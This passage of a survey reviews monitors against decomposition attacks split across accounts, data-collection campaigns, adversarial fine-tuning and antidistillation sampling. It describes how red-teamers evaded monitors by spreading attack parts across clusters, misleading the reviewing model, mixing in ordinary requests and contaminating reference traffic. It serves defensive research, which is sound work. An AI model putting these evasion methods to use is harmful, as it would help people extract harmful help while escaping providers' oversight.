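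A single request can also trigger a review if its own score is high but not high enough for an outright refusal.

In a review, a language model reads the new request together with the most suspicious conversations from the cluster and decides whether to allow the request. The model is instructed to treat similar steps in different sessions as stronger evidence than repetition within one session, and not to refuse people just because they mention security flaws.

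### Why cluster centres save work

Brown and colleagues express the cost of checking one request as

$$T = O(1) + O(dM + M\log M) + q\,C.$$

The first term is the fixed amount of resources that the standard monitor uses. The second covers comparing the request with $M$ cluster centres and sorting the results, and $O(\cdot)$ means that the amount grows in proportion to what is inside the brackets. $C$ is the amount a review uses, and $q$ is 1 if the request triggers a review and 0 otherwise.

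Suppose a provider has a million stored conversations in 5,000 clusters, and each embedding has 1,000 entries. Comparing a new request with every conversation takes a billion multiplications, while comparing it with the cluster centres takes five million, or 200 times fewer. Rebuilding the clusters from all pairs of conversations, as a Clio-style analysis would have to do after every request, would take about a million billion. The drawback of using centres is that each one is an average and may be far from some members of its cluster.

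Reviews are much slower than comparisons, but few requests need one. For about 99% of requests, the delay stayed close to the standard monitor's.

In *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents*, Azarafrooz (2026) tested whether showing the reviewing model everything improves detection, using Claude models on two sets of 54 scenarios. A model that read the full log of all sessions lost about half its recall on the harder set, where the attacks looked more innocent, even though the log fit easily in its context window. A model that read only the 50 highest-ranked messages kept its recall. The test is small and covers one family of models, but it suggests that selecting the evidence improves detection as well as saving money.

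### What the online monitor caught

Brown and colleagues hid recorded attacks among ordinary transcripts of agents that wrote software or used websites. The standard and cross-account monitors both used GPT-4.1-mini, so the difference in their results comes from the cross-account monitor's extra evidence.

| Benign conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Campaigns caught | Benign conversations refused |
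|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Standard | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 | Cross-account | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
| 100 | Standard | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Cross-account | 65.8% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Standard | 85.0% | 9.01% |
| 100 | Cross-account | 85.0% | 4.30% |

Brown and colleagues say that the advantage narrows as benign traffic grows. In these figures, the gap in recall is 6 to 12 percentage points in the lighter traffic and about 11 in the heavier, which is little evidence of narrowing. But the two comparisons use different false-positive rates, so they can't confirm or rule out the claim.

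The last two rows show what high recall costs users. The researchers give an example with 272 harmful conversations and 27,200 benign ones. At a false-positive rate of 4.30%, the cross-account monitor wrongly refuses

$$0.0430 \times 27{,}200 \approx 1{,}170$$

benign conversations. The standard monitor would have to refuse about 2,450 to catch as many campaigns. That is a large improvement, but even if the cross-account monitor flagged all 272 harmful conversations, fewer than one flag in five would be correct. Real misuse is probably much rarer than one conversation in a hundred, so the share would be smaller still. At the stricter setting, the monitor wrongly refuses about 400 conversations but misses a third of the campaigns.

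The monitor also caught attacks earlier. In the slowest 1% of cases, detection took at least 25.4 harmful steps, compared with 37.2 for the standard monitor. Part of this gain arises because the researchers counted a missed campaign as lasting to its final step, so catching more campaigns automatically lowers the detection time. The cross-account setting they used caught 85.0% of campaigns, while the standard one caught 68.3%.

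The benign transcripts came mostly from everyday programming and web tasks. Professional security testers send requests that look much more like an attack, and the researchers' test policy forbade some exercises that security students do legitimately. The false-positive rate for both groups could be well above 4.30%.

It is also unclear how much of this is aggregate misuse in the strict sense, where every part looks harmless on its own. The standard monitor caught more than half of the campaigns while reading one conversation at a time, so many of the parts did not look harmless. The cross-account monitor adds up these suspicious signs. If every part looked like ordinary work, the totals would stay close to those of any other cluster.

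How much the attacker gained from GPT-5.2's help depended on which model coordinated the work. On ten hard security exercises, the weaker coordinator, gpt-oss-120b, solved none alone and about 37% to 40% with help from GPT-5.2. A stronger coordinator, GLM-5, solved 90% alone and 90% to 100% with help, so stopping its requests to GPT-5.2 would have prevented little or nothing.

### Two months of adversarial testing

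The recorded attacks could not react to the monitor, so Brown and colleagues also had six people attack successive versions of it for two months. The testers made more than 100,000 attempts in 2,985 sessions under 1,159 user IDs. They knew how the monitor worked and could see its scores and cluster assignments as they went, so they had far more information than an outsider would have.

The researchers found two general weaknesses. Parts of one attack could end up in neighbouring clusters, so that no cluster accumulated enough evidence for an early review. Ambiguous conversations could also stay in a cluster's memory too long and cause false alarms. In response, they compared each request with a group of related clusters instead of only one, removed duplicates from the stored evidence, and passed only the most suspicious items to the reviewing model.

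The monitor caught 82% of the 644 sessions in which testers tried to mislead the reviewing model itself. It caught all 29 sessions in which testers split a task within one conversation, but with so few sessions, the true rate could plausibly be as low as 90%.

The monitor also helped against ordinary jailbreaks. Testers developing a jailbreak tried variants of it in many sessions, so the reviewing model could compare several attempts even after a tester changed accounts. The monitor flagged requests more often as related activity built up in other sessions. Within a single conversation, the flagging rate rose over the first few thousand words and then levelled off.

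Brown and colleagues conclude that this kind of monitoring does not solve distributed misuse, because an attacker who works hard enough to hide the evidence can still complete part of a task.

### Matching requests by purpose

Clustering by similarity works best when the parts of a task resemble one another, but they often don't. Someone building a robot might ask about battery chemistry, motor torque and sensor calibration, and an ordinary embedding model would place these questions far apart.

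Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TwinGate*, trained an embedding model to place requests together if they serve the same harmful purpose. During training, parts of one harmful task pull each other closer, while harmless requests only push the harmful ones away. Harmless requests never pull on each other, so they stay spread out and do not form tight groups that could look like an attack. TwinGate then blocks a new request if

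$$\max_j\,(z \cdot z_j) > \tau,$$

where $z$ is the new request's embedding, $z_j$ is the embedding of an earlier request and $\tau$ is a threshold. It uses no account data at all.

By itself, this rule would block many popular harmless questions, because each new request closely matches an earlier one. TwinGate therefore first uses a second, unmodified embedding model to check whether a nearly identical request has already arrived. If one has, TwinGate repeats the decision it made for that request.

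TwinGate caught about 77% of harmful tasks that were not in its training data, and wrongly blocked fewer than 0.2% of harmless requests. On average, it first blocked an attack at request 2.65. The opening request generally gets through because there are no earlier requests in the attack to match it against. When Sun and colleagues required three matching earlier requests before blocking, instead of one, recall fell to 51%.

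The false-positive rate is far lower than the online monitor's 4.30%, but it is measured per request, not per conversation. If errors were independent, a harmless conversation with 30 requests would have about a 6% chance of being wrongly blocked at least once.

In the monitor described in *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, August 2026), a small embedding model retrieves the stored requests, from any session, that are most likely to share a purpose with the new one. A language model then reads the new request and the retrieved ones together and judges whether they add up to a harmful task.

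The researchers trained a retriever with 22 million parameters and tested it on reworded requests. Its ten best matches included 64.9% of the other parts of the same task, compared with 58.8% for the best general-purpose model, which was more than 25 times larger. Llama 3.1 8B, used as the judge, detected 49.5% of harmful cases when given one related request from the retriever. With five, it detected 76.5%, and about 91% of its flags were correct.

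Better retrieval would not have raised recall much. When the researchers gave the same judge five requests known to come from the same task, recall was 77.5%. A larger judge, Qwen3-14B, did not help either. It flagged cases less readily and caught only 58.5% of the harmful ones with the trained retriever.

The test was easier than real use in one respect. The store held every request except the one being examined, so the system could retrieve parts of the task that a real attacker would not yet have sent. The 76.5% therefore measures how well the system recognises a nearly complete task, not how early it could intervene.

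Liao and colleagues also hid the parts among 50,000 real user queries. Their retriever's top match came from the right task for 95.7% of requests, so volume alone did little to hinder it. That figure dropped to 77.2% when they added, for each part, five similar requests that served different purposes. In the hardest version of the test, the five retrievers tested found a correct top match for only 51% to 62% of the harmful parts, compared with 88% to 96% of the harmless ones. The researchers ran only the retrieval step on this traffic, so they did not measure the whole system's false-positive rate.

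### What remains detectable when accounts cannot be linked

Both of these systems treat requests that fit together as evidence of a common plan. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, also from August 2026, examines cases where that inference fails. Suppose three accounts each ask for one part of a three-part task. One person might control all three and plan to combine the answers, or three strangers might each have needed one part. The provider's log could be identical in both cases, and then a monitor that works from the log must treat them alike. Neither a better embedding model nor reading the model's answers would help, because both start from the same requests.

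The researchers work out the best result that any such monitor could achieve. Their ideal defender remembers every request, has unlimited computing power and knows exactly which part of which task each request supplies. It doesn't know who will combine the answers. In the hardest case, innocent users ask for the same parts as the attacker, and nothing in the log separates the two. If the attacker gets one try at each part, the lowest achievable success rate for the attack is

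$$\max\left(0,\;1 - \frac{B}{D}\right).$$

$B$ is the number of innocent requests that the defender is willing to block. The defender can stop a task by blocking only one part of it, so it blocks the part that the fewest innocent people request. $D$ is the number of innocent requests for that part, added up over all tasks.

The experiments used 91 programming tasks that models refuse to do when asked directly, and 11,393 innocent requests for the same parts. For this set, $D$ is 1,998. Stopping every attack would thus mean blocking 1,998 of 11,393 matching innocent requests, or 17.5%. If the provider accepts blocking only 1% of them, about 114, then

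$$1 - \frac{114}{1{,}998} \approx 0.94,$$

and the attack still succeeds 94% of the time.

The defender does much better if innocent users keep returning through accounts that the provider recognises while the attacker uses new ones, because the defender can then block requests from unfamiliar accounts. In the most favourable arrangement, this stopped every attack while blocking about 0.8% of matching innocent requests. But it worked less well against repeated attempts. When the defender could block at most 1% of matching requests, attackers succeeded 37% of the time with two tries and 92% with sixteen. A provider that relies on account familiarity therefore has to limit retries or make them expensive.

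The researchers also tested eight practical monitors, including adaptations of TwinGate and of Brown and colleagues' design. They set each monitor's threshold in advance to block at most 1% of matching innocent requests and 0.5% of unrelated ones. Under those limits, the adaptations of TwinGate and the online monitor stopped no attacks. The best monitor that stayed within both limits let 97.6% of attacks succeed. Two of the researchers, Bowen Sun and Chaowei Xiao, had also worked on TwinGate.

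Five of the eight scoring methods separated requests for parts of a task from unrelated traffic with an AUC of about 0.97 to 0.99, but the monitors failed to distinguish the attacker's requests from matching innocent ones. Once the researchers removed a telltale opening that all the innocent requests shared, AUC for this comparison was between 0.49 and 0.54, close to the 0.5 expected by chance.

The exact success rates should be treated with some caution. Four of the monitors, including the adapted online monitor, read only the first 400 characters of text, and the shared opening often pushed the real question past that limit. The adapted online monitor also gave nearly every request the same score once the opening was removed, so it may poorly represent the original, which also reads an agent's actions.

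### Where the studies disagree

The table compares the evidence and the innocent traffic behind the main results.

| Monitor | Evidence | Innocent traffic in the test | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online clustering | Similarity and suspicion scores | Everyday coding and web tasks | 65.8% of campaigns caught, 1.47% of benign conversations refused |
| TwinGate | Shared purpose | General requests and harmless tasks split into parts | About 77% of harmful tasks caught, under 0.2% of harmless requests blocked |
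| Retrieval before judgment | Shared purpose, then a judge | Parts of harmless tasks | 76.5% of harmful cases flagged, about 91% of flags correct |
| Ideal defender without linkage | Everything in the log except who combines answers | Requests for the same parts as the attacker's | 94% attack success when it blocks 1% of matching requests |

The main difference between the two August papers is what counts as a correct flag. In Liao and colleagues' data, each request is labelled with the task it came from, so a flag is correct if the retrieved requests belong to a harmful task. If five strangers happened to request the five parts of such a task, the retrieval system would probably flag them, and by the other paper's standard, that would be blocking innocent people. Liao and colleagues' tests include no such coincidences, so their 76.5% shows that a model can often recognise the task that a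 set of requests forms, but not that it can tell whether one person sent them.

Given this difference, the two papers' results are compatible. Liao and colleagues warn that their system could block innocent users by combining unrelated requests into an apparently harmful plan. Their retrieval results also got much worse when they added similar requests with different purposes. This is a milder version of the condition under which every monitor in the other paper failed.

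The usefulness of these monitors therefore depends on how often innocent people ask for the same parts. In one test on unfamiliar tasks, with one innocent request for each of the attacker's, attackers facing the best monitor within both limits succeeded 40% of the time on the first try and 84% of the time with five tries. With more than eleven innocent requests for each of the attacker's, at least 99% of attacks succeeded on the first try against every monitor within the limits. A cross-account monitor might then work well on unusual requests that few people have reason to send, but badly on routine programming questions.

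Nobody has published the relevant numbers for a real service, because public collections of conversations don't record who combined which answers. Khilar describes the extreme case, in which relays forward ordinary users' requests.

More evidence about identity would improve these monitors far more than better analysis of the requests would. In one experiment, a monitor given perfect knowledge of which accounts shared their answers stopped every attack and blocked no innocent requests.

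## Experiments on detecting data collection from queries alone

Someone who collects harmless answers to train a model may never send requests that add up to a harmful task, so a monitor for such tasks could miss them. But collecting a dataset takes many requests, and as a group they may differ from what ordinary users send. Researchers have tested whether a provider can detect this difference without payment details or network addresses to link the accounts. Most of this work concerns people who copy a model's skills in general, not elicitation attacks.

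### Detectors that watch one account

*PRADA* (Juuti, Szyller and colleagues, 2018) introduced an early detector for image classifiers. Attackers at the time often probed a classifier with artificial images made by altering earlier ones in fixed-size steps. For each new image, PRADA measures the distance to the most similar earlier image from the same client that the model put in the same class. These distances roughly follow a bell curve for an ordinary client but cluster at a few values for an attacker. Once it has about 100 distances, PRADA tests how well they fit a bell curve and raises an alarm if the fit is poor.

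On a model that reads handwritten digits, PRADA detected all three attacks tested without a false alarm. It needed at most 140 queries for two of them and 5,560 for the third. On a model that reads road signs, the setting that avoided all false alarms missed one of the four attacks. A stricter setting caught that attack but raised many false alarms on a legitimate pattern, the series of similar pictures a car's camera takes as it approaches a sign.

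PRADA keeps a separate history for each client, so it never compares images from different accounts. Juuti and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker with enough accounts can evade detection. They estimate that hiding the pattern within one account would take at least three to ten extra queries for every useful one, but an attacker who spreads the queries over many accounts can avoid these extra queries.

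How well the method works also depends on the kind of query. *D-ADD* (2025) found it unsuitable against attackers who send existing images instead of artificial ones. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (Liu, Guo and Dong, 2026) tested it on text, where it flagged 51.6% of ordinary users and only 49.0% of attackers.

### Pooling everyone's requests

Liu and colleagues instead test a whole window of traffic at once, whoever sent it. They turn each request into an embedding and compare the window with past traffic by computing

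$$\text{MMD}^2 = \overline{k}(\text{new},\text{new}) + \overline{k}(\text{past},\text{past}) - 2\,\overline{k}(\text{new},\text{past}),$$

where $\overline{k}$ is the average similarity between pairs of requests. If new and past requests are alike, all three averages are about equal and the result is near zero. If new requests have an average similarity of 0.30 to each other, past ones 0.20 to each other, and the two groups 0.22 across, the result is $0.30 + 0.20 - 0.44 = 0.06$. The detector raises an alarm when the result is higher than nearly all results from comparing past traffic with itself.

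In windows of 1,500 requests, the detector caught 59.0% of attacks that made up 5% of the traffic and 93.7% of those that made up 10%, with false alarms in 0.3% of ordinary windows. It needs large windows, and when Liu and colleagues cut them to 100 requests in a smaller test, it caught only 4.8% of attacks that made up 10% of the traffic. An alarm also doesn't identify the accounts responsible.

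The 0.3% is probably too optimistic for a real service, because the researchers took the past and the new ordinary requests in each test from the same fixed collection, while real traffic changes from week to week. When Khilar ran a version of this detector on real chat logs, with a threshold meant to give false alarms in 1% of weeks, the actual rate was 11.6%.

### How Khilar's monitor works

Khilar's own monitor, published in October 2026, looks for a group of accounts whose requests are unusual in the same way. It starts by giving each account a topic fingerprint. If $\varphi(x_i)$ is the embedding of the account's request number $i$, one entry of the fingerprint is

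$$\rho(\omega) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} e^{-\mathrm{i}\,\omega\cdot\varphi(x_i)},$$

where $\omega$ is a randomly chosen probe. Each term in the sum is an arrow of length 1 whose direction depends on the request's topic. Ten requests on one topic give arrows that point roughly the same way and add up to a length of nearly 10. Ten requests on scattered topics partly cancel out, leaving a length of about 3. The monitor repeats this with hundreds of probes.

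Next, it compares the fingerprint with all traffic from the previous four weeks. It subtracts the fingerprint expected from an account with the same number of ordinary requests, then rescales the difference. An account that asks about popular topics in the usual proportions therefore has no unusual deviation.

The monitor then looks for accounts that deviate together. After removing any shift that all accounts share that week, it compares each pair by

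$$r_{ab} = \frac{y_a \cdot y_b}{|y_a|\,|y_b|},$$

where $y_a$ and $y_b$ are the two accounts' deviations. Suppose three accounts have deviations of (6, 2), (3, 1) and (−2, 6). The first two differ in size but point the same way, so $r$ is 1. The third is at a right angle to both, so its $r$ with each of them is 0. A standard calculation on the full table of these values picks out the group of accounts that most strongly share a direction.

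Khilar added this step after an earlier version failed. That version also considered the size of each deviation, so one person who asked only about chemistry homework could dominate the search. An attacker could also shrink each account's deviation by mixing in ordinary requests, but this changes the deviation's direction much less, so the accounts still resemble one another.

Finally, the monitor scores the group by

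$$T = \ln S_{\text{broad}} - \ln S_{\text{narrow}}.$$

$S_{\text{broad}}$ measures how concentrated the group's requests are on a broad topic, compared with unrelated requests, and $S_{\text{narrow}}$ measures how many are near-copies of each other. If the values are 20 and 2, the score is $\ln 10 \approx 2.3$. Groups of ordinary users often send near-copies, such as the same template with different names, which lowers their score. Weekly changes in traffic tend to affect both values, so they largely cancel out in the score.

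### Setting the threshold

The monitor raises an alarm if a group scores higher than about 99% of the top-scoring groups in past weeks. Khilar compares each past week with the four weeks before it, just as the monitor does with a new week. A threshold based only on early weeks was meant to give false alarms in 1% of later weeks but gave them in 12%.

A common statistical shortcut is to create artificial "normal" weeks by shuffling requests among accounts or by picking accounts at random from different weeks. Suppose thirty students work on the same ten problems in one week, forming a tight group in the real log. Shuffling scatters their requests, so the artificial weeks lack such groups and have low top scores. The provider then sets the threshold too low, and the next real class triggers a false alarm. In a simulation with strongly coordinated ordinary users, picking accounts independently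 caused false alarms 31% of the time with one detector and 100% of the time with another. Resampling whole periods reduced the rate to 0.6%.

### Results on new weeks

Khilar tested the monitor on WildChat, a public log of ChatGPT conversations, treating each scrambled network address as an account. After developing the monitor on one part of the log, Khilar fixed every setting and ran it once on 17 later weeks. The simulated campaigns used 50 accounts, which together sent about 1,640 requests a week. Each account sent about as many requests as an ordinary user, so volume alone would not reveal it.

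The table gives the share of cases in which each of three versions of the monitor raised an alarm. The "several groups" version also compares directions but scores up to 20 groups each week and keeps the highest score.

| What the extra accounts sent | Size and direction | Direction only | Several groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| No campaign (false alarms) | 1.8% | 1.9% | 1.9% |
| Maths problems from a public training set | 86% | 100% | 97% |
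| The same problems, half replaced by ordinary requests | 0% | 57% | 0% |
| Requests chosen to be hardest to detect | 0% | 4% | 0% |

Monitors that checked each account separately caught at most 1% of such campaigns in the development weeks. With a different embedding model, the detection rate for the simple campaign stayed between 86% and 100%. The direction-only version's detection rate for the half-ordinary campaign ranged from 50% to 96%, depending on the run, the embedding model and how much of the week's traffic it analysed.

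The version that scores several groups caught 36% to 42% of half-ordinary campaigns in the development weeks but none in the later weeks used for testing, so a provider that relied on the development results would have badly overestimated it. Khilar also released 184 predictions written down before the experiments, 74 of which were wrong.

The 86% to 100% range applies to a campaign that concentrated on one subject. In the development weeks, the size-and-direction version caught 93% of maths campaigns and 62% of programming campaigns, but only 1% of campaigns that used a broad mixture of generated questions. A monitor that looks for concentration on a topic will do poorly against someone collecting data across many topics.

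The false-alarm rate is also uncertain because Khilar tested many samples of accounts from each week, and samples from the same week are not independent. Two or three of the 17 weeks had at least one false alarm. An alarm is therefore better used to start a review than to close accounts automatically. In the development weeks, nearly all the accounts that the size-and-direction version flagged belonged to the campaign, but it flagged only 12% to 31% of the campaign's accounts. Reviewers would have a reliable starting point but would still have to find the rest.

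### What hiding costs the attacker

An attacker who makes requests look ordinary may also make them less useful. To measure this, Khilar trained a small model on the answers that each campaign would have collected. The model, with 360 million parameters, could solve only 3.5% of a set of school maths problems at the start. It gained 10.4 percentage points from 3,000 answers in the simple campaign. The most useful campaign that escaped every detector raised the score by 4.4 points, or

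$$\frac{4.4}{10.4} \approx 42\%$$

of that gain. Replacing half the maths problems with ordinary requests cost 24% to 48% of the gain, depending on the campaign's size, because the ordinary requests taught the model nothing about maths.

Liu and colleagues also found that disguising the requests made the copy less accurate, in a different task: copying a model that judges whether film reviews are positive. When the attack made up 5% of traffic, two attempts to disguise the requests reduced detection from 84% to 70% and 78%. The copy's accuracy fell from 76.4% to about 67%, on a task where guessing would be right about half the time.

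The 42% is not a reliable limit on what a hidden campaign can achieve. It comes from one small model on one test of 400 problems, where 4.4 points is about 18 problems. The answers came from existing datasets and logs instead of a live, stronger model. Khilar also used a small model to write some of the disguised requests, and requests written by a better model might preserve more of the gain.

### Campaigns in a large population

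In most of these tests, campaign accounts made up 14% to 50% of the monitored accounts. On a service with 100,000 accounts, a campaign using 50 would make up 0.05%. When Khilar reduced the share to 2.5% or less, no detector achieved both useful recall and an acceptable false-alarm rate.

The monitor's main difficulty was finding the right group of accounts. When Khilar gave the scoring step the true list of campaign accounts, that group scored above the threshold even when it made up only 50 of 10,000 accounts. But the monitor didn't have that list, and at that size three other shared patterns were stronger than the campaign's. Scoring several groups helped, but only with thresholds set using knowledge of the test weeks, which a provider would not have. With a threshold that a provider could set in advance, the false-alarm rate was at least 5%.

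Splitting the population into smaller parts can also split up the campaign, so it does not solve the problem. All detectors failed in 352 tests in which each part contained only one campaign account.

Finding a campaign's accounts is much easier when some of them are already linked. Khilar supplied 30% of the accounts, as if payment or network records had linked them, then added the accounts most similar to those. This recovered 96% to 100% of the campaign. The experiment again used ideal thresholds and assumed that the provider knew the campaign's size, but it suggests that comparing requests could be more useful for extending a list of suspicious accounts than for creating one.

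### Customers who test models

Companies often send a model hundreds of standard test questions before they buy access to it. In the development weeks, groups of three or ten accounts running a maths test set off the size-and-direction version in 79% to 80% of weeks, about as often as a campaign did. In the later weeks, the direction-only version flagged all of these tests when ten accounts ran them and 34% when three did. Tests covering many subjects caused alarms in only 2% to 7% of development weeks.

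The monitor caught coordinated requests more often when people had written the questions (94%) than when a model had generated them (79%), although Khilar had expected it to detect something specific to generated training data. It detects groups that concentrate on a topic rare in ordinary traffic, whatever their reason.

Suppose a campaign is active in 4 weeks of a year and a customer tests a model in 12 others. A monitor that catches every campaign week, raises an alarm in 80% of testing weeks and gives false alarms in 2% of the remaining 36 would produce about

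$$4 + 9.6 + 0.7 \approx 14$$

alarms. Only 4 of the 14 would be for the campaign.

### Chat logs and business traffic

WildChat contains people's conversations with a chatbot, but someone collecting a dataset would more likely use an API. Businesses that use APIs run scheduled jobs and reuse templates across accounts, so their ordinary traffic could contain many more coordinated groups. Khilar's results may therefore be too optimistic for an API, but nobody has published the same measurements on API logs.

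Ordinary coordination changed a lot even within WildChat. Khilar found that the strongest pattern accounts shared was 1.14 times as strong as the strongest pattern in shuffled data in the development weeks, and 2.22 times as strong in the later weeks. A provider would have to keep measuring ordinary coordination on its own traffic.

Network addresses are also an imperfect substitute for accounts, because people in one office may share an address and one person may use several. The tests generally left out accounts with fewer than ten requests a week, so they give little information about campaigns that use many accounts with few requests each.

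### Protecting the monitor's history

A monitor that learns what is normal from past traffic is vulnerable if an attacker can influence that traffic. In Khilar's tests on the later weeks, contaminating that traffic cut detection of a simple campaign from 98% to 32% for the direction-only version, and from 89% to zero for the version that scores several groups. A longer history did not help much, because the threshold depends on the highest past scores, which can come from a few contaminated weeks.

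Contaminated reference traffic can also cause false alarms. When Liu and colleagues replaced 5% of their reference traffic with attack queries, their detector wrongly flagged 62.7% of ordinary windows because they looked abnormal compared with the contaminated reference. Replacing 1% left the false-alarm rate unchanged but roughly halved the detection rate for attacks that made up 5% of the traffic.

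Both studies recommend keeping a trusted reference that new traffic cannot change and checking how thresholds drift. This helps only partly. In Khilar's development weeks, a reference frozen from early weeks raised detection of a contaminating campaign from 12% to 44%, but the false alarm rate was 5.2%.

Khilar also simulated a test that does not depend on past traffic. The provider slows down a flagged group in randomly chosen weeks and checks whether similar work increases in other accounts during or just after those weeks. Because the schedule is random, ordinary changes in traffic should match it only by chance. The test detected every campaign that moved its work to unflagged accounts, but it also flagged 82% to 98% of legitimate teams that moved work in the same way. It takes twelve weeks and slows down innocent customers in the flagged group.

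### Elicitation attacks

An attacker working at the rate of Khilar's campaigns could collect 1,000 answers, the number that Kaunismaa and colleagues consider enough for significant uplift, in a little over four days. A monitor that reports once a week could therefore be too late. A provider could check more often, but each check would then cover fewer requests, and Liu and colleagues' detector lost most of its power in small windows.

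Khilar's estimate of how much hiding the data collection hinders an attacker may not apply either, because it comes from a model that lacked the skill it was learning. Another small model already had much of the skill and mainly needed to learn how to present its answers. It gained 9.8 points from 100 maths answers and no more from 900. Hiding the collection by making half of the requests ordinary ones did not reduce the gain.

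Elicitation attacks on hazardous chemistry seem to fall between these cases, because in Kaunismaa and colleagues' experiments Llama learned more than how to present answers but gained little new factual knowledge. An attacker might therefore hide the collection more easily than in Khilar's main experiment.

Answers on distant subjects produced much less uplift, so an attacker has a reason to concentrate on a few advanced topics. This could help the defender, because Khilar's monitor detects that kind of pattern. A provider could also monitor only the accounts that ask about those topics. If 1,000 innocent accounts and 50 campaign accounts asked about them, the campaign would make up almost 5% of the monitored group, compared with 0.05% of a service with 100,000 accounts. However, many of the innocent accounts would belong to students and scientists with similar questions, and nobody has published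 a test of whether the monitor could tell them from a campaign.

### Services that train the model for the customer

Some providers offer fine-tuning as a service. The customer uploads a dataset, and the provider trains one of its own models on it and runs the result. The provider therefore has the complete dataset and the finished model, neither of which it has when someone trains an open-weight model privately.

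Microsoft screens fine-tuning data for harmful content before training and tests the finished model before the customer can use it, according to its *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)*. OpenAI tests the finished model in 13 safety categories and blocks it if it fails too many tests in any category, according to its *Supervised fine-tuning*. *Fundamental Limitations in Defending LLM Finetuning APIs* (Davies, Winsor and colleagues, 2025) shows that checking training examples one by one misses harm that appears only when they are combined, just as checking answers one by one does.

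*Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (Egler, Schulman and Carlini, 2025) tested a broader check. An AI agent received the whole fine-tuning dataset and could question the model from before and after training. It could also run safety tests adapted to what it found in the data. It then gave each fine-tuning job a risk score from 0 to 10. The agent audited eight harmful jobs, whose datasets passed ordinary content moderation, and five benign ones, 20 times each.

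The agent caught 56.2% of harmful jobs at a 1% false-positive rate with all its tools, but only 23.1% with access to just the dataset. Therefore, even having all the training examples was often not enough to tell what a model would do after training on them.

The 56.2% is uncertain because there were only 100 audits of benign jobs, so a 1% false-positive rate allows only one false positive. When Egler and colleagues allowed none, the same set of tools caught only 6.2%. A smaller set, without the tool that summarised the whole dataset, caught 45.3% with no false positives. Some benign jobs were also hard to classify because ordinary fine-tuning can accidentally weaken a model's safeguards.

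These checks protect the provider's own models from harmful fine-tuning but do not cover elicitation attacks, which train open-weight models elsewhere. OpenAI is also winding down its fine-tuning service, which no longer accepts new users. Active customers can start training jobs until January 6, 2027, according to a notice quoted in *OpenAI’s self-serve fine-tuning availability*, a thread on the company's forum.

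## Experiments on altering outputs and tracing models trained on them

A monitor has to pick a campaign out of ordinary traffic, which is often impossible. A provider can use two other defences without recognising the campaign. It can change how its model writes so that other models learn less from the answers, or look for traces of those answers in another model after training. Both involve a source model, whose answers someone collects, and a copy, which learns from them.

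### Choosing words that teach a copy less

A language model gives every possible next token a probability, then picks one at random according to those probabilities. Often, several tokens would do equally well. *Antidistillation Sampling* (Savani, Trockman and colleagues, 2025) favours tokens that readers can accept but that would make a model trained on the output worse at a chosen task.

The provider doesn't know which model the copier will train, so it uses a small stand-in, called a proxy. It first calculates which tiny change to the proxy's parameters would raise the proxy's errors on the task fastest. As the source model writes, the provider compares the proxy with and without that change:

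$$\hat\Delta(x) = \frac{\ln p(x;\,\theta + \epsilon g) - \ln p(x;\,\theta)}{\epsilon}.$$

Here $x$ is a possible next token, $\theta$ is the proxy's parameters, $g$ is the harmful direction and $\epsilon$ is a small number. If the worsened proxy gives a token a higher probability than the normal one does, training on that token would tend to push a copy in the same harmful direction. The source model then picks each token with a weight proportional to

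$$p(x)^{1/\tau}\,e^{\lambda \hat\Delta(x)},$$

where $p(x)$ is the source model's own probability for the token, $\tau$ is the usual setting for randomness and $\lambda$ is the strength of the defence.

Suppose the candidates are "so" (probability 0.5), "hence" (0.4) and an unrelated word (0.001), with $\hat\Delta$ values of −0.1, 0.3 and 1. With $\tau = 1$ and $\lambda = 1$, the weights are about 0.45, 0.54 and 0.003. "Hence" becomes more likely than "so", and the text reads just as well. With $\lambda = 8$, the weights are about 0.22, 4.4 and 3.0, so the unrelated word would be chosen from these three almost 40% of the time.

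The published samples show the same pattern. At a setting where the source model solved 82% of problems, one solution was readable apart from an odd phrase near the end. At 71%, another began with unrelated words and a false statement that the model could not help with sales calculations, then solved the problem correctly.

In Savani and colleagues' tests, the copy came from a different model family than the proxy, so the provider did not need to guess the copier's model. When the source model still solved 70% of maths problems, training on its answers made the copy perform worse than it did with no training. Making the source model's choices more random also had this effect, but only once the source model's accuracy had fallen to 20%.

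### Retests against a copier who adapts

Those results are for a copier who trains on the answers unchanged. In *The Distillation Game*, Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with a copier who adapts to the defence. They also tested their own defence, Product-of-Experts, which needs less computation and mixes the source model's probabilities with those of a smaller model. The table gives accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems.

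| Defence | Source model | Copy, ordinary training | Copy, adapted training | Time to write an answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87% | 57% | 57% | 1× |
| Antidistillation sampling | 82% | 34% | 52% | 2.9× |
| Product-of-Experts | 82% | 39% | 49% | 1.6× |

Antidistillation sampling lowered the source model's accuracy by about five points and nearly tripled the time it needed. It lowered the accuracy of an unprepared copier's model by 23 points, but by only about five when the copier adapted. The researchers consider this a lower bound on how much leaks, because they tested a simple form of adaptation. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues, 2026) found that the protection almost vanished after the copy had further training, except at a setting that cut the source model's performance by 86%.

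*Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) uses a second language model to rewrite the source model's step-by-step reasoning before anyone receives it. The best version left copies trained on the rewritten reasoning below 20% accuracy on two maths tests, a reduction of up to about 61%. The source model's accuracy rose by about 3% on one test and 22% on the other because the rewriter corrected mistakes. According to the paper, the effect stayed strong against copiers who adapted. But Allouah and colleagues found that rewriting can make the reasoning much less useful to someone who wants to check it, so users may lose something even when accuracy rises.

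Rewriting also protects only the reasoning. Companies such as Anthropic already withhold their models' full reasoning from users, and Kaunismaa and colleagues obtained their uplift by training on answers.

### Giving many accounts the same answer

In *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling*, Diao, Gai and colleagues (2026) change only the source of randomness, without changing the model's output probabilities. A computer makes its random choices from a seed, a number that determines the whole series of choices. So the same model given the same question and seed writes the same answer.

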